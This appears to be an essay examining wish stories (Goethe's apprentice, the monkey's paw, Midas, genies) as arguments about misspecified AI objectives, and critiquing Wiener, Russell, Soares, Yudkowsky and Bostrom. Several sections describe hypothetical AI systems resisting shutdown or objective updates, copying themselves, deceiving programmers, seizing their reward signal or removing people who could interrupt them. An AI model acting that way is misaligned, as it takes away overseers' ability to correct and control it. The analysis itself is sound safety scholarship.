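# Genie, King Midas and Sorcerer's Apprentice Stories as Arguments about Misspecified AI Goals

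## Norbert Wiener's use of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw

For more than sixty years, writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have borrowed plots from old stories about wishes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses King Midas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom write about genies. They use these stories to illustrate misspecified goals, which are goals given to a machine that differ from what the person giving them wants.

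The philosopher Daniel Dennett called short stories built to draw out a judgement "intuition pumps". "They're not arguments, they're stories," he says in Brockman (1996), *Intuition Pumps*. He liked them but thought some were deceptive, and he took a test for them from Douglas Hofstadter, which *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* describes at length. The test is to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs", changing one detail at a time. If changing a seemingly irrelevant detail reverses the judgement, that detail was producing it.

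A harsher objection is that invented stories are not evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that people who hear about advanced AI think of *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and then reason as if those events had happened. A novelist has to pick one course of events and can never write "I don't know". The complaint applies equally to wish stories. The broom floods the house because a poet wrote it that way, so the flood is not evidence about machines. At best, a tale can suggest a mechanism, which someone then has to show exists in real machines.

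### The 1960 paper

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave the lecture behind his best-known warning in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Most of it is about a machine that plays checkers, and the tales come late.

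The simplest game-playing machine gives a numerical weight to features of a position, such as pieces lost or freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers program could beat its programmer, though it remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout the game. The programmer had chosen the features but not the weights or the resulting tactics, which he might understand only after the game was over.

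Wiener then applied the technique to nuclear war. A machine could not learn to fight one from experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. It would have to train on war games, and somebody would have to write down what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener warned, the machine may well find a policy that would "win a nominal victory on points" at the cost of everything else, including national survival. The points are a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the machine tries to increase as a stand-in for what people care about. This example, which involves no magic, is the paper's clearest case of a misspecified goal.

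Wiener also used the sorcerer's apprentice to argue a point about timing, that an off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. The apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and is close to drowning when his master comes back. If the boy had needed to look up the stopping charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Even if the machine is not especially fast, the owner's information may arrive so late that he goes bankrupt on a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

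Wiener then turns to the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son. The company admits no responsibility but offers £200 in consolation.

In his general statement of the problem, Wiener expected disaster "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" in pursuit of a common purpose. If the communication of that purpose between them is incomplete, he wrote, the results will be "unsatisfactory". He saw more at stake with a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to gather the data in time. In that case, he argued, people had better check beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really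 desire" or only "a colorful imitation of it". Someone who can watch and interrupt a machine can tolerate a badly stated purpose for a while, so much of the danger in Wiener's account comes from being unable to intervene.

### What the tales contain

According to Wiener, the stories all assume that "the agencies of magic are literal-minded", meaning that they act on the wording of a request and ignore its evident purpose. The original stories don't fit this description very well.

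In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, the apprentice orders the broom to fetch water and fill the bath. The order is sound, since he wants a full bath, and a truly literal-minded servant would stop once the bath was full. The broom keeps fetching water. The apprentice tells it plainly to stand still, but it responds only to a magic word, which he has forgotten. Phrasing the goal better would not have saved him. When he splits the broom with a hatchet, an episode Wiener leaves out, both halves get up and fetch water. The poem supports Wiener's point about brakes but gives almost no support to his point about literal wording.

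Jacobs, in *The Monkey's Paw*, comes closer. Mr White's wish mentions money and does not mention his son, and the money arrives. But the sergeant-major who brings the paw from India explains that a holy man put a spell on it to show that "fate ruled people's lives" and that anyone who meddled with fate would be sorry. Suppose Mr White had asked for £200 and no harm to his son, Herbert. If the paw were merely literal, the extra clause would protect Herbert. Since the spell exists to make wishers sorry, the harm would presumably fall on Mrs White instead, or on something else nobody had thought to list.

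Another way to test the monkey's paw story is to remove the holy man's lesson. Dennett proposed a similar test for a story about free will in which scientists with evil intent design a man to do evil. The intent was supposed to be irrelevant to the story's point, so he suggested taking it out to see what remained. Without the holy man's lesson, the paw will deliver £200 by any route, and few of the many possible routes involve a fatal accident. Herbert himself jokes about finding the cash in a big bag in the middle of the bed. A literal reading of the wish explains why nothing in it rules out his death, but the holy man's lesson is needed to explain why he dies.

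An argument about machines therefore needs something to replace the holy man, a reason why a machine pursuing its goal would damage things people value. In Wiener's own examples, the reason is that the objective leaves some of those things out, which is also the subject of the Midas story. Past a certain point, every extra bottle costs the factory owner money, and a war machine may sacrifice cities to gain points.

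The third tale is the worst fit. In Edward Lane's translation of the *Arabian Nights*, which Hivemind's *The Story of the Fisherman* reproduces, nobody makes a wish. A poor fisherman nets a sealed brass bottle, which he plans to sell, and opens it. The genie inside spent his first hundred years vowing to enrich whoever freed him, and later vowed to grant his rescuer three wishes. After six centuries, he grew angry and vowed to kill the man, letting him choose only how to die. The fisherman survives by doubting aloud that so large a creature could fit into the bottle, then sealing it when the genie climbs in to prove it. The story is about releasing something hostile, and the fisherman never gives the genie a purpose that he could have stated incompletely.

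### The paw and the djinnee

Wiener had earlier used the stories in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to represent two kinds of decision-making machine. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw. It will be "completely literal-minded", so Wiener argued that people should let it decide their conduct only after examining the laws by which it acts. A machine that learns is like the bottled djinnee, and will "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or even in ways they could accept. In a 1949 text quoted by *Vice*, Wiener wrote, "The genie in the bottle will not willingly go back in the bottle."

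Wiener used chess to explain how a real machine could act like the djinnee. A designer can build the rules of the game into a learning machine as constraints, so that learning changes only its tactics. If the designer leaves the rules out, the machine may change "without notice" from a chess player into something that performs a different task. This happens because the designer left open something he took for granted, not because of any ill will.

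In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold all three tales and now expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Magic, he wrote, "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has written survival into the definition of victory. This seems to contradict his 1950 book, in which learning stopped a machine from being literal, but the two are consistent if a learning machine is literal about its criterion of success and free in its methods. The checkers program, for example, could not decide to lose, but it could find ways of winning that its programmer had not thought of.

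The 1964 book also gives more practical advice about stopping a machine, and this advice doesn't depend on the tales being about literal-mindedness. Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. If nobody can inspect a machine until it reaches its goal, that chance is lost, and the designer has to foresee every step. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He had less faith in fail-safe devices, which direct a breakdown into some harmless form. They work against a danger that engineers already understand, but he thought they had very little value against one that nobody has recognized.

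### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program that impressed Wiener, was not persuaded. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to show, he said, are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set.

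Samuel's objection is a fair reply to the djinnee and to talk of genies who refuse to go back into bottles, but it does little against the war game and the bottle factory. Those cases already assume a machine that does only what it is instructed to do. The factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by carrying out his program. Samuel concedes most of what Wiener needed when he mentions subsidiary intentions, because the trouble lies in the steps that follow from an instruction and that nobody has looked at. Wiener had also anticipated the objection. He opens his paper by attacking the slogan that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put into it, and his target is the inference that people can therefore step in whenever they like. Even if Samuel was right about where the program's moves came from, he could still find out too late what they were.

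Since then it has become less clear what "put in" means. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk he gave at Google as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2017) at first sounds much like Samuel. "The AI system is its source code," he said, and its processor simply executes one instruction after another. He later discussed gradient descent, in which a program trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Engineers write that procedure, but they don't write the rules by which the finished network acts, and often they can't read them either. Soares expected that a powerful system trained this way would, by default, end up with a goal that closely matches the intended one in training but departs from it in some new situations. As a precedent he cited evolution,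 which selected human brains strictly for passing on genes and produced people who use birth control. One precedent doesn't prove a rule, but it does show that a process can produce an outcome nobody specified. Samuel's claim is therefore true of a trained network's training code, but not of its behaviour in any sense that would reassure people.

Samuel (1981) stood by his opinion in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he described the late Wiener as having developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", given all the good that computers had done. That is hard to dispute on the record up to 1981. Yet Samuel also remarked that computers had been used mainly to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was still not fully realized. The machines Wiener worried about, which would run on their own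 towards a stated goal with nobody able to step in, mostly did not exist yet, so their dangers could not be judged from that record.

### Soares's broom

Soares also used the apprentice story, in the version from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. He asked what program would make a broom behave like that. In his answer, the broom has a scoring function, estimates the expected score of each available action, and takes one whose expected score is high. If the score is 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it is not, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

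Soares found two faults in this modest-looking goal, which gives no points per pail and so does not directly reward an overflow. The score leaves out everything else that Mickey cares about, and the broom maximizes the *expected* score. Even when the broom is 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full, there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Another pail reduces this doubt, so a broom with time and water to spare fetches another.

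Invented numbers can illustrate the imbalance. Suppose more pails would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% but also create a 50% chance of a flood, which the owner values at minus 10.

- The broom's expected score goes from 0.999 to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009.
- The owner's expected loss from the flood is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Because the flood does not appear in its score, the broom fetches the pails even though its owner loses more than five thousand times what the broom gains. If Mickey added the flood at its true value, the same broom would stop unless it put the chance of a flood below 0.009%, about one in eleven thousand. That change would not account for anything else Mickey forgot to include.

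This version explains the harm without a holy man who wants to teach a lesson. The harm comes from a search for small improvements that gives no weight to anything else. Dennett's test also shows which part of the story matters. The result stays the same if the cauldron is replaced with a bottle order or a war game, but the extra pails disappear if "as probable as possible" is replaced with "stop at 99.9%".

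Replacing the routine with a calculation also gives the broom a reason to resist being stopped, which Wiener's broom lacks. Suppose the probability that the cauldron is full is 99.9% when Mickey reaches for the axe. It stays at 99.9% if he succeeds and rises to 99.99% if something prevents him. Preventing him therefore adds 0.0009 to the broom's expected score, and nothing in the score counts against doing so. If the cauldron were still empty, preventing him would add nearly a full point. The broom doesn't have to be programmed to fear death or want freedom. It only needs a model of its surroundings good enough to predict that a stopped broom fills no cauldrons, and Soares limited his claim to systems that have one. He suggested that such a system might copy itself elsewhere or trick its programmers into thinking it safer than it is.

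Goethe's broom doesn't resist being stopped. It doesn't dodge the hatchet, and it goes back to its corner when the old sorcerer orders it to. The apprentice can't stop it only because he doesn't know the word. A broom that calculated how best to fill the cauldron would have a reason to keep the sorcerer out of the house, because his return would lower its expected score. Wiener's remedy of keeping a way to stop the machine within reach would work on Goethe's broom, but it would work on the calculating broom only if the designers had removed its reason to interfere.

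Adding a suspend button turned out to be awkward. Soares considered changing the score so that pressing the button switches the goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The broom then has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it, and will try to bring about whichever outcome is easier to score well on. He also considered adjusting the score so that both outcomes are always worth the same. This removes the motive to tamper, but it is mathematically equivalent to telling the broom that nobody will ever press the button. A system built that way will approve a software update that deletes the button as dead code.

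## King Midas and objectives that leave things out

Stuart Russell chose the story of King Midas. In one respect it suits an argument about machines better than the monkey's paw does, because the god who grants Midas's wish means no harm.

### How the story ends

In Brookes More's translation of Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (1922), Midas looks after a lost companion of the god Bacchus, and the grateful god lets him choose a reward. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus agrees, though he is sad that Midas has chosen something harmful. The king happily turns a twig, a stone and an apple to gold. But when he sits down to eat, the bread hardens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. He admits his mistake and begs for help, and Bacchus sends him to wash the gift off in the river Pactolus.

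Nobody dies in Ovid's version. The god also frees the hungry king in the version by the Roman mythographer known as Hyginus, which is included in *Midas*, Theoi's collection of ancient sources. The daughter who turns to gold came much later, in Hawthorne's *The Golden Touch*, part of a children's book of 1852. Hawthorne introduces her as a girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of". She recovers too, when Midas sprinkles her with river water.

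Writers on AI usually prefer a harsher ending. In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Midas's food, drink and family turn to gold and he dies "in misery and starvation" (quoted on Goodreads' *Human Compatible Quotes* page). This version has some ancient support. In the *Politics* (available from IntraText), Aristotle asks how something can be wealth if a man can have plenty of it and still starve, like Midas.

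Ovid's Midas and Russell's make the same wish, but Ovid's survives because he can ask Bacchus to undo it, while Russell's starves. Russell's version therefore combines a bad objective with the lack of any way to withdraw it, and the wish explains only the bad objective. Wiener had treated the inability to interfere as a separate condition, and an argument that applies the Midas story to AI also needs a reason to expect that people will be unable to interfere with the machine.

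According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell uses a genie story rather than Midas, remarking that people granted three wishes always use the third to undo the first two. Ovid's Midas is, in effect, also allowed to undo his wish.

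### Russell's technical claim

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, Russell (2014) described a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He claimed that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

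The *k* variables make up the proxy objective, and anything else people care about is an omitted variable. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes a robot told to cook a high-protein dinner in a house with no meat. The robot cooks the cat because its objective omits the cat's sentimental value.

Adding more items to the objective only partly solves the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh said that a self-driving car that puts safety above everything else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. She had often sat behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. In his 2022 essay, Russell accepts that a fixed objective can be adequate on a simulated Go board, but he thinks there is very little chance of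 specifying one completely and correctly in the real world.

The myth is a poor illustration of this claim because nothing in it optimizes. The golden touch is a fixed rule that changes whatever Midas handles. The wish also didn't omit his bread, since he asked for *everything* he touched to change. To illustrate Russell's problem, the story would need an optimizer in place of the touch, such as a steward ordered to maximize the king's gold. The steward might sell the bread and then the palace doors, even if Midas never touched them.

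### From "often" to a theorem

Russell qualified his claim with "often". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which opens with Midas starving to death, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when the claim holds.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can change the world only through a robot, whose proxy objective includes fewer than *L* attributes. The robot raises the proxy as far as the resources allow, and the person knows nothing else about how it will behave.

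They prove in their Theorem 1 that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted variable ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This isn't necessarily bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which they don't. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good for the person is compact. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Maximizing *any* incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, however low, if the floor of an omitted variable is low enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it the robot can maximize some incomplete proxy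 while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

A small invented example shows the mechanism. Let Midas's utility be gold plus food, *g* + *f*. Resources require that e^g + e^f be at most 2, so each further unit of either costs more than the last, and food can't fall below −10. (Zero is an arbitrary reference point, so negative amounts just mean "less than usual".) A robot that maximizes gold alone, and wastes nothing, passes through these states:

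| Stage | Gold | Food | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| Best point for Midas | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Back to the starting utility | 0.49 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
| Halfway to the food floor | 0.69 | −5.00 | −4.31 |
| End | 0.69 | −10.00 | −9.31 |

At first the robot helps, because Midas is short of gold. After the second row it harms him, although its score keeps rising. Giving up the last five units of food adds about 0.003 of gold. If the floor were −100 instead of −10, Midas would end at about −99.3 with almost the same amount of gold.

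Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but gives the system only the first two. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes go into the proxy. The numbers come from a model, not a real platform, so they show that the pattern is possible but not how common it is. They do suggest that good early results are weak evidence for a proxy, since someone who checked the gold robot only in its first stage would have judged it a success.

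### When the claim fails

Small changes to the gold example can remove the harm. If food can't fall below −0.5, the robot stops with Midas at about −0.17, better than where he started. An incomplete objective can be tolerable if something, for example a law or a physical limit, keeps the things people care about from falling far.

The harm also depends on the rate of exchange between gold and food. Suppose each unit of gold always takes exactly one unit of food, so that *g* + *f* can be at most 2. A robot that starts with all the resources in use will still drive food down to −10, as Theorem 1 requires, but gold rises to 12 and Midas's utility stays at 2 throughout, so the extreme value does him no harm. In the first example he is harmed because each further unit of gold takes more food than the last, which makes each trade worse for him. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth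 less to him, would have a similar effect.

The model also leaves out cases where the omitted variable contributes to the proxy. In the model, cutting food always frees resources for gold. But if miners dug the gold, starving them would reduce output, so a robot that maximized gold would feed them as long as it needed them. Serving people's interests often helps a system meet its objective in this way, which probably explains why many crude targets do little damage. This protection is weak, because it ends once the system finds a substitute for them.

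Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection, that the extreme values depend on the machine aiming for an extreme. He imagines an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods give 10 widgets and efficient ones 15, while dominating the world's industry gives 10,000 and taking over the world gives vastly more. If the AI maximizes widgets, taking over the world is attractive. If its target is exactly 15, it can apparently run the factory efficiently and leave everything else alone.

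Armstrong then finds a problem with his own proposal. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. Accidents make output vary, and the expected penalty equals the variance of output plus the squared distance between average output and 15. A well-run factory can make the second term zero, but the AI can still improve its score by reducing the variance. To hit even this ordinary target with near-perfect reliability, it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interrupt production.

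This is close to Soares's broom, which fetched more pails to become surer that the cauldron was full. The same change to the goal helps here. An AI that needs only to land between 14 and 16 on 95% of days has no reason to control its suppliers once it reaches 95%. So Russell's claim holds best for systems that keep looking for improvements, however small, and have enough power to find them.

### Gold as a means

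Midas also made the mistake of wishing for gold as an end in itself, when it is mostly useful for getting other things. Aristotle's *Politics* distinguishes acquiring riches, which has no limit, from managing a household, which needs wealth only for some further purpose.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when a machine is rewarded for means as if they were ends. Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1 per step and where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state. The intermediate state is valuable only because it leads to the goal.

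Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the goal is worth 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds once in 1,000 steps. An agent that keeps going for the goal earns 99 about every 1,002 steps, or roughly 0.1 per step. If the proxy wrongly credits the intermediate state with 5, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying there forever, compared with about 0.1 per step if it keeps going for the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average available.

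Marklund and colleagues call a proxy conflated if it mixes the true reward with the long-run value of being in a state. Their main theorem generalizes the point to any conflated proxy in which the share of long-run value stays above some fixed minimum, however small. If the goal reward is large enough and escape from the common state is rare enough, the best policy for the proxy is the worst one under the true reward. The proxy still rewards the goal highly, but it fails because it also rewards a step on the way.

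The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the authors think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar problems where the best states are hard to return to and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

### A machine that asks

Russell concludes that people should stop giving machines fixed objectives. On this view, a request is evidence, but not proof, of what someone wants. In an interview with Conn, he imagined how a better robot would answer Midas: "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" It would then suggest that Midas point at particular objects and say a magic word.

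In Hawthorne's version, Midas is asked to confirm his wish, but the questions are too general to reveal the problem. The stranger asks whether he is quite sure the gift will satisfy him and whether he will ever regret it. "How could it fail?" says Midas. Russell's robot does better only because it already treats food and relatives as likely to matter, and so mentions them. A machine without that information would get the same confident answer the stranger got.

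In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from people's choices. The formal version is a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

This gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

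- If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it announces the plan and the owner stops it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Soares's broom loses points when someone stops it, whereas this robot gains, because being stopped is evidence that its plan was bad. But the calculation assumes that the owner judges well. If the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by going ahead. If the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, that threshold falls to 1%. The robot therefore has less reason to defer as it grows more confident, which is a worry if its confidence is misplaced.

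Russell describes his assumptions as "reasonable (if not strictly true)". In the basic game, the human knows the reward, but Midas didn't know what he wanted until he tried to eat. Researchers have extended the game to people who are unsure of their own preferences, but Russell's 2022 essay still lists serious open problems. People make mistakes, so a machine that took every move as deliberate might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine could gradually shape them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

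Learning from choices can also bring back the confusion of means and ends. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. They analysed a common method that learns rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events. The method assumes that people judge only what happens within each sequence. If people also consider what is likely to follow, it can learn the long-run value of a state as though it were the reward. In the three-state example, that again leads to the worst possible policy.

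Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a simpler remedy, in which the person checks the world at regular intervals and changes the proxy. At each check, the person picks the attributes where a little more resource would do the most good. In the gold example, extra gold does more good than extra food at the start, by a ratio of about 2.7 to 0.6. The benefits become equal when gold and food are both at zero. This is the best point for Midas, and he can switch the robot off there. If the robot overshoots, he can tell it to pursue food.

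They proved that this procedure improves the person's situation at every step until the most important attributes matter equally. The proof assumes that the robot sacrifices omitted variables only when doing so serves the proxy. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes that the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks it, and that the person knows which attributes currently matter most.

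Finally, the robot must let the person change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this in their proof and note that designers would have to ensure it. A robot that cared only about its current proxy, such as gold, would have a reason to prevent the next update, since it would collect less gold if it were switched to pursuing food.

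## Genies and Bostrom's perverse instantiation

A list of exemptions might have saved King Midas, but Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that no list is long enough to make a wish safe with a powerful enough genie. He described three kinds of genies: those to whom a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent.

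### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky replaced the genie with a mindless device, the Outcome Pump, to keep malice out of the story. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. If he asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before it happens. He can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1.

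The pump's owner is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up her photograph, has the scanners pick out her body, and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so the pump should avoid any outcome that would upset its owner enough to press it. The button was supposed to register regret but registers only presses, so it has no effect when a burning beam kills him as he reaches for it. Soares ran into a similar problem with his suspend button.

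If the owner rules out any outcome that scatters the building's materials, his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also forbids crumbling the walls until the building has no boundaries, or waiting until after the fire for a rescue worker to carry out her body. Each patch forbids an event, but the owner objects to these events only because his mother dies in them. Asking for her to be alive and outside is better, but it leaves out burns and trauma, as well as what the pump may sacrifice to save her, such as the family dog, a convicted murderer or every copy of a Bach fugue. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," Yudkowsky concluded, and a genie that shared all of that morality would not need to be told the wish.

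He also gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that limited their own breeding. When researchers enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves. This is better evidence than the exploding building because it actually happened, and the process that produced it had neither malice nor a mind.

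### How hard the pump pushes

Dennett's test here is to vary how strongly the pump favours one outcome over another. A commenter on the post pointed out that people get rescued from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and hurl them out. The pump only selects among things that could have happened anyway, so an outcome's weight is its chance without the pump times the chance that the pump doesn't reset it.

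As an illustration, suppose the prior chance is 1 in 10 for a rescue and 1 in a million for an explosion, and that the pump strongly prefers the explosion:

- The rescue has a weight of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- The explosion has a weight of 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099.

The rescue is still about 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the owner's settings favour it by more than 100,000 to 1.

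Yudkowsky uses much less extreme settings for a different task, getting money out of a mysterious machine, where he makes $100 ten times as likely as $10 to escape a reset. If the owner treated distance the same way, an explosion that threw his mother ten times as far as a firefighter would carry her would be only ten times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. A short deadline is more dangerous. If she has to be 100 metres away within five seconds, no ordinary rescue is fast enough and only strange outcomes are left. The commenter concluded that the unsafe wishes are the ones with a very low prior probability.

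Another reader replied that what matters is the physical probabilities, not a person's estimates of them. When the owner presses Enter, the firefighters' positions may already determine whether anyone can arrive in time. A rescue might then be less likely than a chain reaction in the gas main. Nobody in the exchange could calculate which was more likely.

The commenter's argument does explain why a gentle pump would usually be safe. Ordinary rescues go well because firefighters want people to live, so the pump's starting probabilities already reflect much of what the wish leaves out. Researchers have since proposed "quantilizers", systems that use this by choosing at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary options. This makes no option more than 100 times likelier, so a one-in-a-million explosion would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. Yudkowsky's conclusion is right for a device that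 pushes hard towards rare outcomes, but too strong for a gentler one.

### Bostrom's failed repairs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the problem to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter called *Is the Default Outcome Doom?* A superintelligence, in his sense, greatly outperforms the best human minds across many fields. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of those who set it. His examples run through a series of goals, several of which try to repair the one before:

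| Stated goal | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses our facial muscles into constant smiles |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make us happy | Implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres |
| Act so as to avoid the pangs of bad conscience | Removes the part of itself that produces guilt |
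| Maximize your future reward signal | Seizes the signal and fixes it at its maximum |

People can smile without being happy, so the programmers ask for happiness instead. But people want more than a pleasant feeling, which the AI could produce with electrodes in their brains. Bostrom thought the AI could do this more efficiently by copying people's minds into a computer, recording a minute of ecstasy and replaying it forever. Giving the AI a conscience fails because it can stop feeling guilty without behaving well. The last goal, maximizing reward, is easy to write in code and works as long as the AI has to please its trainer to get its reward. It stops working once the AI can control the reward directly.

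Bostrom also argued against setting modest targets. An AI told to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps counting them, much as Soares's broom kept fetching pails. Telling the AI to accept any plan with a 95% chance of success removes the reason to keep counting. But the first such plan it considers might be the one that makes success as probable as possible, however much it harms everyone else. Stopping at 99.9% has the same gap, because a threshold doesn't determine which plans the AI considers first. Still, a system that considered ordinary factories first would choose one of them. Bostrom argued that a sensible plan isn't guaranteed, but he didn't show that an extravagant one is likely.

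In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) made a broader version of this complaint. He argued that Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had formed the goal of wiping them out, but don't show that one is likely to form that goal. He expected machines to become capable agents gradually, and researchers to work out how to control them along the way.

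Bostrom gives a reason to distrust gradual progress in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more. Until then, good behaviour was the best available means to its goal, so years of it would not have revealed the problem, even if the AI never pretended.

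In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner criticized the definition of perverse instantiation. He argued that it would include move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, because the designers could not have intended a move that no human had thought of. But an unintended action does not necessarily violate anyone's intentions. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win by the rules, and the move helped it do so, whereas people who ask an AI to make them smile do not want their faces paralyzed.

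Wolf-Brenner's other example, which is harder to dismiss, is of a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning his diet and gets ham and cheese. Wolf-Brenner would not blame the cook, who knew only half of what the customer wanted. That seems fair, but even if the cook is not at fault, the customer still gets a sandwich he won't eat.

### Would it know what we meant?

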